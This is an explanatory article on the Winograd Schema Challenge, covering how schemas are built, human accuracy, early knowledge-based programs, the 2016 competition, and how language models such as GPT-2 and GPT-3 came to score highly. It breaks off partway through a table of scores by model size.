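# The Winograd Schema Challenge and Other Commonsense Language Tests: How They Were Beaten and What That Shows

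## What a Winograd schema is and why it was proposed as a test

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test of language understanding for computer programs. Each question gives a short text containing a pronoun, and the program has to pick which of two people, things or groups the pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. For several years programs did little better than guess; by 2019 the best of them answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly. The test takes its name from an example that Terry Winograd, who built one of the early language-understanding programs, published in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972):

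> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar allows either group in both versions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, attribute the change to readers' knowledge of motives. Someone who fears that a demonstration will turn violent has a reason to refuse the permit, and demonstrators who advocate violence give the council a reason to refuse it. Stereotypes about councils and demonstrators probably help too. Winograd had translation in mind as a practical use. In an earlier wording, which Davis (2011) records in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, the people who want to demonstrate are women, so anyone translating the sentence into French must choose between a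 masculine and a feminine "they".

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque's first example has become the standard one: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

People answer this without hesitation, but the knowledge they use takes a while to spell out. To fit in a suitcase is to go inside it, and a thing can go inside a container only if the container has room for it. So if something doesn't fit, either it is too large or the container is too small. "Because" introduces one of these causes. "Too big" means too big for some purpose, here packing, and a trophy that is too big for a suitcase may still be a small trophy. The reader needs all of this to match "too big" to the object that was supposed to go in and "too small" to the object that was supposed to hold it. As Kocijan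 and colleagues note, the same facts apply to a picture on a printed page or a quart of milk in a bottle. A program that had this knowledge could use it in many places besides this sentence.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, called the special word. Each sentence is one half of the schema, and a test uses only one half of each schema.

Other schemas require longer chains of everyday knowledge. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, 2016) works through one in which a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller. The next sentence is "He was immediately taken to the emergency room." To work out that "he" is the teller, a reader needs to know that stabbing causes serious wounds, that wounded people need medical care, and that emergency rooms provide it. If the special phrase is changed to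 "police station", "he" is the customer, and the reader needs facts about crime and arrest instead.

### Six conditions

Kocijan and colleagues list what a pair of sentences must satisfy to count as a schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different one of the two in each sentence.
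4. Selectional restrictions, meaning limits on which nouns a word can sensibly describe, do not settle the answer.
5. The frequency with which words occur together does not settle it either.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

The fourth condition rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could answer while ignoring the rest of the sentence. The fifth rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternative. A school bus can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program could answer from that association alone. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012)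 fixes this example by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. It also recommends arbitrary personal names, such as "Joan" and "Susan", because nothing connects them with any particular special word. The paper calls a schema that resists this kind of lookup "Google-proof".

Their informal standard for the sixth condition was that an untrained reader, "your Aunt Edna, say", should be able to answer immediately. They showed how a promising pair can fail this standard. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner is clearly Bill. The other half needs a word that makes Frank the winner, and "pleased" does not work, because Frank might well be pleased that Bill won. They fixed the pair by making Bill a longtime rival and having Frank feel either "vindicated" or "crushed".

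The first two conditions can be checked by reading the sentences, but the others are much harder to check, and Davis's notes on individual schemas show how rough the methods were. In one schema, Joe's uncle can still beat him at tennis even though "he" is thirty years older, or younger. Davis worried that "uncle" might simply be associated with "older", and in January 2011 Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" against 9.6 million for "uncle younger". But it reported 357 million for "older" alone and 93 million for "younger", so relative to how common each word is, "uncle" was more strongly associated with "younger". Davis kept the schema and warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, later conceded that counting search results was much too simple a measure, and that nobody had specified which body of text the fifth condition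 refers to. Later researchers found published schemas that violate that condition.

### Why ignoring the special word earns 50 percent

Pairing the sentences protects the test against a large class of shortcuts. Suppose a program follows a rule that takes no account of the special word, such as "choose the noun closest to the pronoun". With the special word left out, the two halves of a schema are the same text, so the rule gives the same answer for both. The correct answers are opposite. The rule is therefore right on one half and wrong on the other, and if the tester picks the half at random, its chance of being right is

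½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The result holds for any such rule and for any mixture of such rules. On a test that included both halves of every schema, the rule would score exactly 50 percent. If the test instead used one random half from each of 100 schemas, the score would vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

This matters because such rules work on ordinary prose. For example, Morgenstern and colleagues note that when a sentence has a subject and an object and the next sentence begins with a pronoun, the pronoun more often refers to the subject. By that rule, the pronoun in the bank example would refer to the customer both times, which is right for the police station and wrong for the emergency room.

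The proof does not cover a rule that looks at the special word and little else. A program that only checks whether "fast" appears more often with "racecar" or with "school bus" can answer correctly despite the pairing, without understanding what happened. Conditions four and five are meant to prevent this, but the designers had only their own judgement and a search engine to check whether a schema met them.

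### The case against the Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner. Turing thought that if she cannot tell after a long, unrestricted conversation whether the partner is a person or a machine, we should be prepared to say that the machine thinks. Levesque first presented his alternative at a symposium on commonsense reasoning, which the website Commonsense Reasoning announced for March 2011 at Stanford University. He and his co-authors accepted Turing's emphasis on behaviour and his use of typed English, but they objected to using free conversation as the test.

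A machine in Turing's game has to deceive the interrogator. If asked how tall it is or what its parents are like, it must evade the question or make up a human answer. Levesque and colleagues thought a machine should be able to show that it thinks without pretending to be a person. Conversation also makes it easy for a program to avoid answering questions. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, played a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and some of those people believed they were talking to a human. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, judges had five minutes, and the transcripts are full of puns, jokes and outbursts, with few direct answers to direct questions. Even after a longer conversation, two people reading the same transcript may disagree about whether the machine passed.

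The complaint grew stronger in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded ten of thirty judges, after five minutes of conversation, that it was human. The organisers of the Winograd challenge wrote on the Commonsense Reasoning website that this probably revealed more about how easily some people can be fooled than about the chatbot's intelligence.

Levesque and colleagues considered two other replacements. One was the captcha, the distorted string of digits that websites use to keep programs out. People could read it and the programs of the day mostly could not, but they could imagine a classifier that learned from an enormous database of distorted digits and did as well as people. They doubted that anyone should call this thinking. The task was too narrow to support a general conclusion. This is a good objection, and it is not obvious why it wouldn't also apply to a test based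 on pronouns, as several colleagues pointed out in the first years of the challenge.

The other candidate, recognising textual entailment, asks whether one sentence follows from another. From the news that the police have recovered Edvard Munch's "The Scream", it follows that Munch painted "The Scream". "The Winograd Schema Challenge" approves of the format because a program cannot evade a yes-or-no question with a joke, but it finds the meaning of "follows" unclear. Most people would agree that the recovered painting was worth more than $1,000, although the news report does not strictly entail it. Asking what was too big for the suitcase avoids this problem. Anyone can understand the question, and a computer can mark the answer. The paper estimates that fifty questions, which a person could finish in about 25 minutes, would be enough to rule out guessing.

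### What the designers took for granted

The proposal depended on inferring knowledge from right answers. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could change the answer from one group to the other. They considered background knowledge the only sensible explanation of how people answer correctly. Their bolder conclusion was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. They preferred to defend the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking if a person did it.

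This is a reasonable account of people. Applying it to machines also requires assuming that they can't reach the right answers any other way, and the paper supports that assumption with little more than the claim that a statistical method is unlikely to work. The authors expected success to come from knowledge-based systems, which store facts in a formal language and reason over them step by step. If statistical methods over large bodies of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". Shortly afterwards they wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything resembling reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. But the test scores only the answers, so it can't exclude such a system.

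In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) wrote that the best outcome would be for researchers to move away from learning from text and return to the foundations of commonsense reasoning.

They also assumed that good schemas would be easy to write. Kocijan and colleagues recall that the original plan was to generate large numbers of them from a restricted vocabulary, with a separate set for each area of common sense, so that researchers could measure progress in a single area such as spatial reasoning.

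### Writing the sentences

Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for about a month. He produced three schemas an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more", and ended with 89. This fits the 2012 paper's estimate that about 100 examples would take one or two weeks of work. That much work was tolerable for a single small set, but the method does not scale. WinoGrande, for comparison, is a set of about 44,000 schema-like sentences that crowd workers wrote in 2019. At Davis's pace, one person would need more than 7,000 hours to write a collection that size, even if the ideas kept coming. Morgenstern and colleagues judged that writing new schemas even every second year would be too burdensome.

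The main obstacle was English itself, because pronouns follow rules of usage that linguists only partly understand and that can override common sense. Both halves of the trophy schema work, but if the reason is changed to "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", no reader will take "it" to be the suitcase, even though common sense favors that reading. The linguist Andrew Kehler found a similar effect in the Winograd example that gave the test its name. In "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, although only the order of the sentence has changed and the two groups have the same motives as before. So even in this example, people use more than knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun.

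Many candidate sentences never became half of a usable pair. "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" looked promising, with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish", but "foolish mistake" is a much more common association than "foolish book". Davis also came across a newspaper sentence about a living novelist who found letters from a nineteenth-century novelist to "his great-great-grandmother". Changing the last word to "friend" would have made a schema, but Davis dropped it because he had misread the pronoun himself when he first read the article.

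Levesque contributed eighteen schemas, the linguist Ray Jackendoff four, and David Bender twenty. These and a few from other sources brought the public collection to 150. A version in a stricter machine-readable format contains 285 sentences. Researchers usually report results on the first 273, called WSC273, to keep their scores comparable with older ones.

Some researchers complained that a set this small cannot separate good programs from lucky ones. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues calculated that the best of ten programs answering at random has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55 percent. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the test was meant to distinguish a program scoring 50 percent from a person scoring about 95, not to resolve differences of a few points, and that 100 sentences are more than enough for that. This reply works for programs as weak as those of 2011,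 but less well for comparing two programs that both score around 90. Kocijan and colleagues also grant that 100 or so schemas cover only a small part of common sense.

### How well people do

Levesque and colleagues expected people to score close to 100 percent, but the usual figure is lower. In 2015, Bender tested 403 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that each worker answered 40 questions, taking about 15 seconds on each, and that they got 92.1 percent right overall. Some of the errors seem to come from unfamiliar subject matter, since Bender found that people's scores varied with how well they knew the concepts in a sentence (cited in Isaak and Michael, *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*).

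Davis and colleagues tested 89 new schemas on human readers. They made two sets of questions, each containing one sentence from every schema, and gave each set to nine people. Most were computer science students at New York University, and only some were native English speakers. The average scores on the two sets were 92 and 93 percent, and individual scores ranged from 84 to 100 percent. On three of the 178 sentences, fewer than half the readers chose the intended answer, which the researchers blamed on bad design. Only 38 of the 89 schemas had no wrong answers on either sentence. The researchers set the threshold for "near human" performance at 90 percent, which they called conservative.

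Human accuracy on WinoGrande is 94 percent, again measured with crowd workers. In a footnote to a 2018 paper on gender bias, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues report human accuracy of 86.5 percent on WSC273, but they do not describe how they measured it. Kocijan and colleagues call that figure anomalously low, and without a described method there is little reason to prefer it to Bender's.

A recent experiment suggests that human accuracy on Winograd schemas depends on how people's answers are combined. In *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, Petersen and Spalek (2025) gave German schemas to 100 native speakers and collected ten answers for each sentence. On sentences translated from WSC273, individuals were right 85 percent of the time, while the majority answer was always right. On sentences derived from WinoGrande, individuals were right 61 percent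 of the time and the majority 74 percent. The task was harder than the original because people chose among three German pronouns instead of two nouns, and some answers counted as errors were sensible readings in which the pronoun referred to the whole situation. The percentages do not carry over to English, but the gap between individuals and majorities is a reason to check which of the two any human baseline reports.

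### Training and practice

The designers supplied no training examples. Kocijan and colleagues explain that the designers saw no point in a program trained specifically on Winograd schemas, and meant the test for programs whose developers claimed they could resolve pronouns in general. The programs that eventually scored well had learned from text in ways that blur the distinction between training for the test and learning the general skill.

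A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training sets through repeated small corrections. A pretrained language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict words in a large body of text before giving it a specific task. Nobody has to mark the right answers by hand, because the right answer is the word that appears in the text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task, in this case sentences labelled with the correct referent.

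Researchers can also test a model without fine-tuning it on the task. In a zero-shot test, the model gets the question with no worked examples, as an ordinary person taking the test would. In a few-shot test, the prompt (the text given to the model) begins with a few solved questions, but the model's internal numerical values don't change. Fine-tuned models had far more practice, since the training sets for Winograd-style questions ranged from about 1,300 to about 40,000 solved sentences.

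## Programs before 2018 and the 2016 competition

Most early programs worked roughly as the challenge's designers had hoped, by finding a relevant fact about the world and reasoning from it. Kocijan and colleagues describe three steps that these programs usually shared. They first parsed the sentence, working out how its words relate grammatically. They then looked for background knowledge in a database or on the web. Finally, they combined the parse with this knowledge to infer what the pronoun referred to.

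### One schema, step by step

Sharma (2019), in *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge*, built a program of this kind and illustrated it with the sentence "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak." Its parser turns the sentence into a graph, in which the points are words and labelled lines show how they are related, such as who is doing the lifting. Each word also gets a class, so "man", "son" and "he" are all persons, and "lifts" and "lifting" both count as "lift".

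The program then searches the web for sentences that mention the same actions and properties. One result was "She could not lift him because she is weak." The pronouns' genders make it clear who is weak. From this sentence the program extracts the general rule that if person 1 could not lift someone because person 2 is weak, then person 1 and person 2 are the same person.

In the last step, the program also turns the rule into a graph and tries to match every part of it to a part of the original sentence. Words can match only if they belong to the same class. Person 1 matches "man" and person 2 matches "he", so the answer is the man. If nothing matches, or if different matches lead to different answers, the program gives no answer.

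Sharma tested the steps separately, which shows where the losses occur. In the first experiment, he prepared the graphs and rules by hand. A single rule of this form was enough for 240 of the 291 sentences, and the program answered all 240 correctly. Another 26 needed more than one fact. For "Mary tucked her daughter Anne into bed, so that she could work", the program would need to know that a child who has been tucked in may sleep, and that a parent whose child is asleep may be able to work. The other 25 required a comparison of likelihoods. In one, Sam's painting of shepherds and sheep goes wrong and "they" look like dogs. The reader has to judge that sheep look more like dogs than shepherds do.

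In the second experiment, an automatic parser built the graphs for the 240 sentences, while Sharma still supplied the rules. The program answered 200 correctly and missed the other 40 because of parsing errors. When it also had to find the rules on the web, it answered only 120 correctly, or 41 percent of the full set. Sharma blamed this drop on limited access to a search engine.

Kocijan and colleagues summarise these results as 84.2 percent with hand-prepared input and under 50 percent with the automatic parser. The first figure is evidently 240 out of the 285 sentences in the standard collection. The second makes the parser look worse than it was, because the program still answered 69 percent of the 291 sentences when it used automatic parsing with hand-written rules. The program lost twice as many answers to the search for knowledge as to the parsing.

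The 84 percent figure also calls for some caution. Anyone who writes the rule about lifting already knows who is weak, and the rule nearly restates the schema. The figure measures how many schemas fit one form of rule when a person supplies the contents. It was still a large advance by that measure, since Sharma credits two earlier systems that reasoned from supplied knowledge with solving 8 and 72 sentences.

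### Counting words on the web

Other researchers used many weak sources of evidence instead of one exact rule. The program in Rahman and Ng (2012), *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, combined eight kinds of evidence and learned from solved examples how much weight to give each. For "Lions eat zebras because they are predators", it searched Google for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators". If one phrase had at least 20 percent more results than the other, the program counted that as evidence that "they" meant the animal in that phrase.

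This does not work for names, because nothing on the web will show whether John or Jim is more likely to be arrested in "John killed Jim, so he was arrested." The program therefore replaced the names with "killer" and "victim", which it took from FrameNet, a database of common situations and the roles people play in them. It also used narrative chains, which are sequences of events, learned automatically from text, that tend to involve the same person. In one such chain, the person who escapes is also the person who is punished. This was enough for the program to pick Tim as "he" in "Ed punished Tim because he tried to escape."

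Rahman and Ng asked 30 undergraduates to write sentence pairs and kept 941 pairs. After training on 70 percent of them, their program answered 73 percent of the remaining questions correctly. The Stanford resolver, a general program for working out which expressions refer to the same thing, would have scored 55 percent if it had guessed wherever it gave no answer.

But the students' sentences were easier than Levesque's, and Rahman and Ng said they were working on a relaxed version of the challenge. A proper schema is supposed to be hard to answer from search counts. A version of their program that used only the Google counts answered about 40 percent of the test questions, and 82 percent of those answers were correct.

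The program's errors also show how little of each sentence it used. Search counts could establish that lions are predators, but they rarely helped when the answer depended on how two events were connected, because a query long enough to describe both was likely to return nothing. Narrative chains connect events, but only those expressed as verbs, so they could not link being angry with shouting in "Ed shouted at Tim because he was angry."

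### Scores on part of the collection

Many programs could not process every published schema, and researchers often reported accuracy only on the sentences that suited their method. In 2015, Sharma and colleagues reported 69 percent accuracy for an earlier program on a selected subset. Isaak and Michael (2016), in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, put that subset at 38 percent of the collection. If the program had guessed on the rest, its expected score would have been about 57 percent. Even that estimate may be too high, since Kocijan and colleagues report that the program did no better than chance when Zhang and Song tested it on a different subset in 2018.

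Early neural networks had the same problem. Quan Liu and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, trained networks on pairs of events that are often cause and effect, such as robbing someone and being arrested. The method builds on the neural association models that *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning* (2016) had applied to schemas. One of the group's 2017 papers reported 70 percent, but Kocijan and colleagues mark this result as coming from a modified test set, which usually means a hand-picked subset. Another, also based on cause-effect pairs, reported 52.8 percent on all of WSC273. The standard deviation of a guesser's score on 273 questions is about three percentage points, so 52.8 percent is indistinguishable from guessing.

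According to Kocijan and colleagues, the first program to beat chance on all of WSC273 was the one in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues, 2018). It searched the web for sentences resembling each schema and chose an answer with hand-written rules. It got 156 of the 273 schemas right, or 57.1 percent. Kocijan and colleagues think it did better than earlier programs more because it found better knowledge than because of its reasoning.

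I would not put much weight on its being first, though.

In 2016, a program by Isaak and Michael that drew its knowledge from Wikipedia correctly answered 170 of the 286 sentences then in the published collection. It got 89 wrong and left 27 unanswered. Even counting the unanswered sentences as errors, it scored 59 percent, which guessing would reach only about once in a thousand attempts. The 286 sentences differ slightly from the WSC273 set.

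Isaak and Michael also give two higher figures, 65.6 percent, which leaves out the unanswered sentences, and 70 percent, which also leaves out pairs where the program gave the same answer to both halves. In one such pair, firemen arrive before, or after, the police "because they were coming from so far away", and the program chose the firemen both times. Dropping these pairs is hard to justify, since a program that gives the same answer twice has not used the special word.

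### The competition in New York

The only formal competition took place on July 11, 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in New York. Nuance Communications, a speech and language software company, had announced its sponsorship two years earlier. The organisers planned two rounds, with Winograd schemas only in the second. The first round used pronoun disambiguation problems, which are passages containing an ambiguous pronoun, taken from published prose and sometimes slightly edited.

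In one sample problem, adapted from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly "as if it had been her own". The last phrase implies that "she" is not the baby's mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March. Morgenstern and colleagues chose such passages partly because schemas took so long to write. They also thought that real prose would cover kinds of common sense that a few schema writers might miss, and would be closer to a practical task. But a passage from a novel has no second half, so these problems lacked the protection that pairing provides.

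Under the rules, entrants had to score at least 90 percent to reach the second round or win a prize, and more if the people who checked the questions agreed especially closely. Patrick Dhondt, a Dutch entrant, wrote on his blog, Artificial Detective, that the prize for 90 percent was $25,000. He also mentioned a $1,000 prize for 65 percent, which is not in the plan Morgenstern and colleagues published.

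Accounts of the competition mention both four contestants and six systems. Both numbers are right, because Liu's team entered three programs. Dhondt lists the scores after a recount:

| Contestant | Method | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu's team | Neural networks and a database of everyday facts | 35, 35 and 29 |
| Nicos Isaak | Knowledge extraction and a probabilistic engine | 29 |
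| Patrick Dhondt | Hand-written logical rules | 29 |
| Denis Robert | Logical inference | 19 |

The best score was therefore 58 percent. Guessing would have earned less than 50 percent because some pronouns had more than two candidates. Dhondt puts the guessing rate at 45 percent, with two to five candidates per pronoun, while Charlie Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that it was 44 percent, a difference of less than one question. Both figures are plausible, since guessing on a test with 42 two-way questions and 18 three-way questions would give an average score of exactly 45 percent.

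Getting 35 answers right, or 58 percent, is slightly more impressive against that rate than against a coin toss. If the questions were independent, a single guessing program would get 35 or more right about 2 or 3 percent of the time, and the best of six guessing programs would do so about 10 to 14 percent of the time. The result is weak evidence that Liu's method worked at all, and none of the other contestants did appreciably better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues say that most of them had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples.

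The late change of format may have hurt the entrants too. Dhondt had practised on published schemas and learned about the prose passages three weeks before the deadline for postal entries. Some prospective contestants withdrew. Robert's program, which scored below the guessing rate, was not designed for more than two candidates.

Many of the errors Dhondt described in his own program had little to do with common sense. The program read "Edward" as a direction, like "backward", shortened it to "Ed", and then could not find "Ed" among the possible answers. It did not recognise "under his wing" as an idiom. In another passage, someone mistakes tulip bulbs for onions and puts them in hamburgers, and the program had no information about onions.

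The correct answers from Dhondt's program are just as hard to interpret. Of the 29 correct answers, 21 came from rules about grammar and continuity, such as the rule that a pronoun in an active role usually refers to the last noun in an active role. When he switched off all his commonsense rules except continuity, the program got the same number right. He still thought the other rules had helped, because the correct answers seemed more random without them, but the total did not reflect this difference. He concluded that the passages mixed too many language problems with the commonsense ones to be a good test of either.

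No one qualified for the second round, so the organisers did not hold it. Davis had written 60 new schemas for the competition and kept them in reserve. Ortiz said that the next competition would be held in February 2018 at the New Orleans conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, although he did not expect anyone to pass it. According to the organisers' web page, however, the competition ran only once, the sponsor has since withdrawn, and there is no longer a cash prize. Later in 2018, language models trained only to predict words reached 63.7 percent on WSC273.

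## How a language model answers a schema without training on schemas

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) compared two versions of each test sentence using language models trained only to predict words. They did not use the parsers and databases of facts that earlier programs relied on. Their best score on WSC273 was 63.7 percent. Two years later, a much larger model scored 88.3 percent with the same method.

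### Turning a pronoun into two probabilities

The program first replaces the pronoun with each candidate. For the trophy schema, this gives two sentences:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big.

> The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big.

The language model then computes a probability for each sentence, and the program picks the candidate whose sentence is more probable. The model's input contains no question and nothing that marks the sentence as part of a test.

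The probability of a sentence comes from the model's ordinary work of predicting the next word. For a sentence of n words, the model multiplies n predictions:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The product is tiny for any sentence of normal length, but this doesn't matter because the program only checks which of the two products is larger.

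### Why a rare noun causes errors

Trinh and Le compared two scoring rules. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, while partial scoring uses only the words after the candidate:

full score = P(before) × P(candidate | before) × P(after | before, candidate)

partial score = P(after | before, candidate)

The words before the candidate are the same in both sentences, so their probability cancels out. The two rules therefore differ only in the middle factor, the probability of the noun itself before the model reaches "too big". If "trophy" is rare in the training text, this factor can be small enough to outweigh the rest of the sentence. Trinh and Le gave this explanation for a typical error.

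The following probabilities are invented to show how the rules can disagree:

| Invented probability | the trophy | the suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, after "because the" | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "too" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "big" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Partial score | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Full score, without the shared opening | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |

Partial scoring correctly picks the trophy. Full scoring picks the suitcase, because "suitcase" is five times as likely as "trophy" and the word "big" favors the trophy by only three to one. If we change "big" to "small" and swap the last pair of probabilities, both rules pick the suitcase. Full scoring therefore gives the same answer to both halves of the schema and gets one of them right, as would any rule that ignores the special word.

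On WSC273, Trinh and Le's first word-level model scored 53.8 percent with full scoring and 56.4 percent with partial scoring. Their model that reads text letter by letter scored 51.3 percent with both, although they wrote that partial scoring clearly won for every model they compared. In later tests of GPT-2, a larger model from OpenAI, partial scoring was better by about five or six points. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) reports 53 percent with full scoring and 59 percent with partial scoring, using the average over words instead of the product.

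One of Trinh and Le's figures makes the gain from partial scoring look much bigger. They reported that partial scoring corrected 64 of the 102 wrong answers that one model gave under full scoring. A model with 102 errors has 171 of the 273 answers right, so 64 more would raise its score to 86 percent. But the best score they listed for any single model was 62.6 percent, or 171 right answers. Either partial scoring also turned about 64 right answers into wrong ones, or the counts mean something different from what the paper suggests.

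They also tried dividing the full score by the number of times the noun appears in the training text. This helped, but on WSC273 it worked less well than partial scoring. A noun's overall frequency only roughly indicates how likely it is at a given point in a sentence, especially when the sentence has already mentioned it.

On the 60 prose passages from the 2016 competition, the word-level model scored 60 percent with full scoring and 53.3 percent with partial scoring. Trinh and Le attribute this difference of four questions to the small size of the set. Five of their models combined answered 42 questions correctly, or 70 percent, compared with 35 for the competition's winning program.

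Partial scoring removes the advantage of a common noun, but not associations like the one between "racecar" and "fast".

### Scoring a model that fills in blanks

Google trained BERT, which it released in 2018, by hiding some of the words in a passage and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. To use such a model on a schema, researchers replace the pronoun with a blank (a "mask") and compare the probabilities of the two candidates there. Unlike a model that predicts text from left to right, BERT can use "too big" directly, even though the phrase comes after the blank.

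This sounds like a cure for the rare-noun problem, but in principle it has the same weakness as full scoring. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(candidate | before, after) = P(before, candidate, after) / P(before, after)

The numerator is the full score, and the denominator is the same for both candidates. A model with perfectly consistent probabilities would therefore rank the candidates the same way under both methods, and any bias toward the more common noun would remain. BERT's probabilities are not necessarily consistent, so the two methods can give different answers in practice.

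Candidates of different lengths cause another problem. BERT divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each mask stands for one token. Suppose "the demonstrators" takes two tokens and "the city councilmen" takes four. Neither phrase fits in a single mask. If each phrase gets one mask per token, the longer phrase tends to score lower because its score is the product of more probabilities.

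In another example with invented numbers, the model gives each of the four tokens in "the city councilmen" a probability of 0.4 and each of the two tokens in "the demonstrators" a probability of 0.2. The products are 0.4⁴ = 0.026 and 0.2² = 0.04, so "the demonstrators" scores higher even though each of its tokens is half as likely. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) handles this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. This is equivalent to comparing 0.4 with 0.2, so "the city councilmen" now scores higher. Averaging is a convention, and it doesn't make the two tests identical, because the model scores one phrase in a sentence with four blanks, which suit a longer phrase, and the other in a sentence with two.

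### How Trinh and Le reached 63.7 percent

Their models were recurrent networks, which read text in order and update an internal summary after each step. Some processed whole words and others letters. The training text included a billion-word benchmark, web pages, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, and books from Project Gutenberg. Ten models trained on these sources together answered 61.5 percent of WSC273 correctly.

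Trinh and Le then built a training collection for the test. They ranked the documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, by how many sequences of one to four words they shared with the test questions. They kept the top 0.1 percent, nearly a million documents, and named the collection STORIES because most of it was narrative. The highest-ranked document includes a passage about a boy who whips a pony for refusing to jump a gate, in which the reader has to work out what each "he" and "him" in a long run refers to. A single word-level model trained on STORIES scored 62.6 percent. Adding four such models to the original ten raised the final score to 63.7 percent, only three more correct answers than the single model gave.

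Trinh and Le did not train their models on labelled answers, but they used the test questions to choose the text in STORIES, so the test still influenced the training. The effect on the headline score was small, since the ten models trained without STORIES scored only two points lower. The choice of text made much more difference to a single model. A word-level model trained on Gutenberg books scored 56.4 percent, six points below the one trained on STORIES.

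Trinh and Le thought their results indicated "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". To support this, they checked which words decided each answer. They divided each word's probability after the correct candidate by its probability after the wrong one. In the invented trophy example, this ratio is 1 for "is" and "too" and 3 for "big". The special word had one of the two highest ratios in 97 of 133 correctly answered questions. For schemas whose special word comes before the pronoun, they used models trained on reversed text and found the special word in 18 of 45.

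These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Partial scoring covers only the words after the candidate, and there are often just a few. With three words, as in "is too big", two picked at random would include the special word two-thirds of the time, and the paper gives no chance rate for comparison. A mere association between the special word and one of the nouns would also produce a high ratio.

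### GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, February 2019) introduced GPT-2 and reported that it scored 70.7 percent on WSC273, or 193 correct answers. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that can draw directly on every earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

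The developers collected about 8 million documents by following links on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three points from users, which they treated as a sign that people had found the page worthwhile. They avoided choosing text to suit the test. A single general-purpose model trained on this collection beat Trinh and Le's combination of fourteen models by seven percentage points.

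The change of architecture alone does not explain this. Trinh and Le had also trained a transformer, on Wikipedia, and it scored only 54.1 percent.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it on WSC273 with partial scoring. It answered 241 of the 273 questions correctly (88.3 percent) without worked examples or fine-tuning.

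Leaving out these results makes the history of the challenge look more abrupt. The timeline in the review by Kocijan and colleagues goes from failure in 2018 to a fine-tuned model's 72.5 percent in May 2019, without mentioning Trinh and Le or GPT-2. The review also credits its first author with the first system to do much better than chance, though GPT-2 had come within five questions of the 72.5 percent score three months earlier.

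### Did the ability emerge suddenly?

People often call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and it appears, more or less abruptly, in larger ones. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and GPT-3 in several sizes, so we can test this description against their scores. Radford and colleagues plotted their results by model size, and *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018, later updated) gives exact figures for two of the smaller GPT-2 models. The table shows how the models scored when given no worked examples.

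| Approximate parameters | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| 350 million | – | 72.9% |
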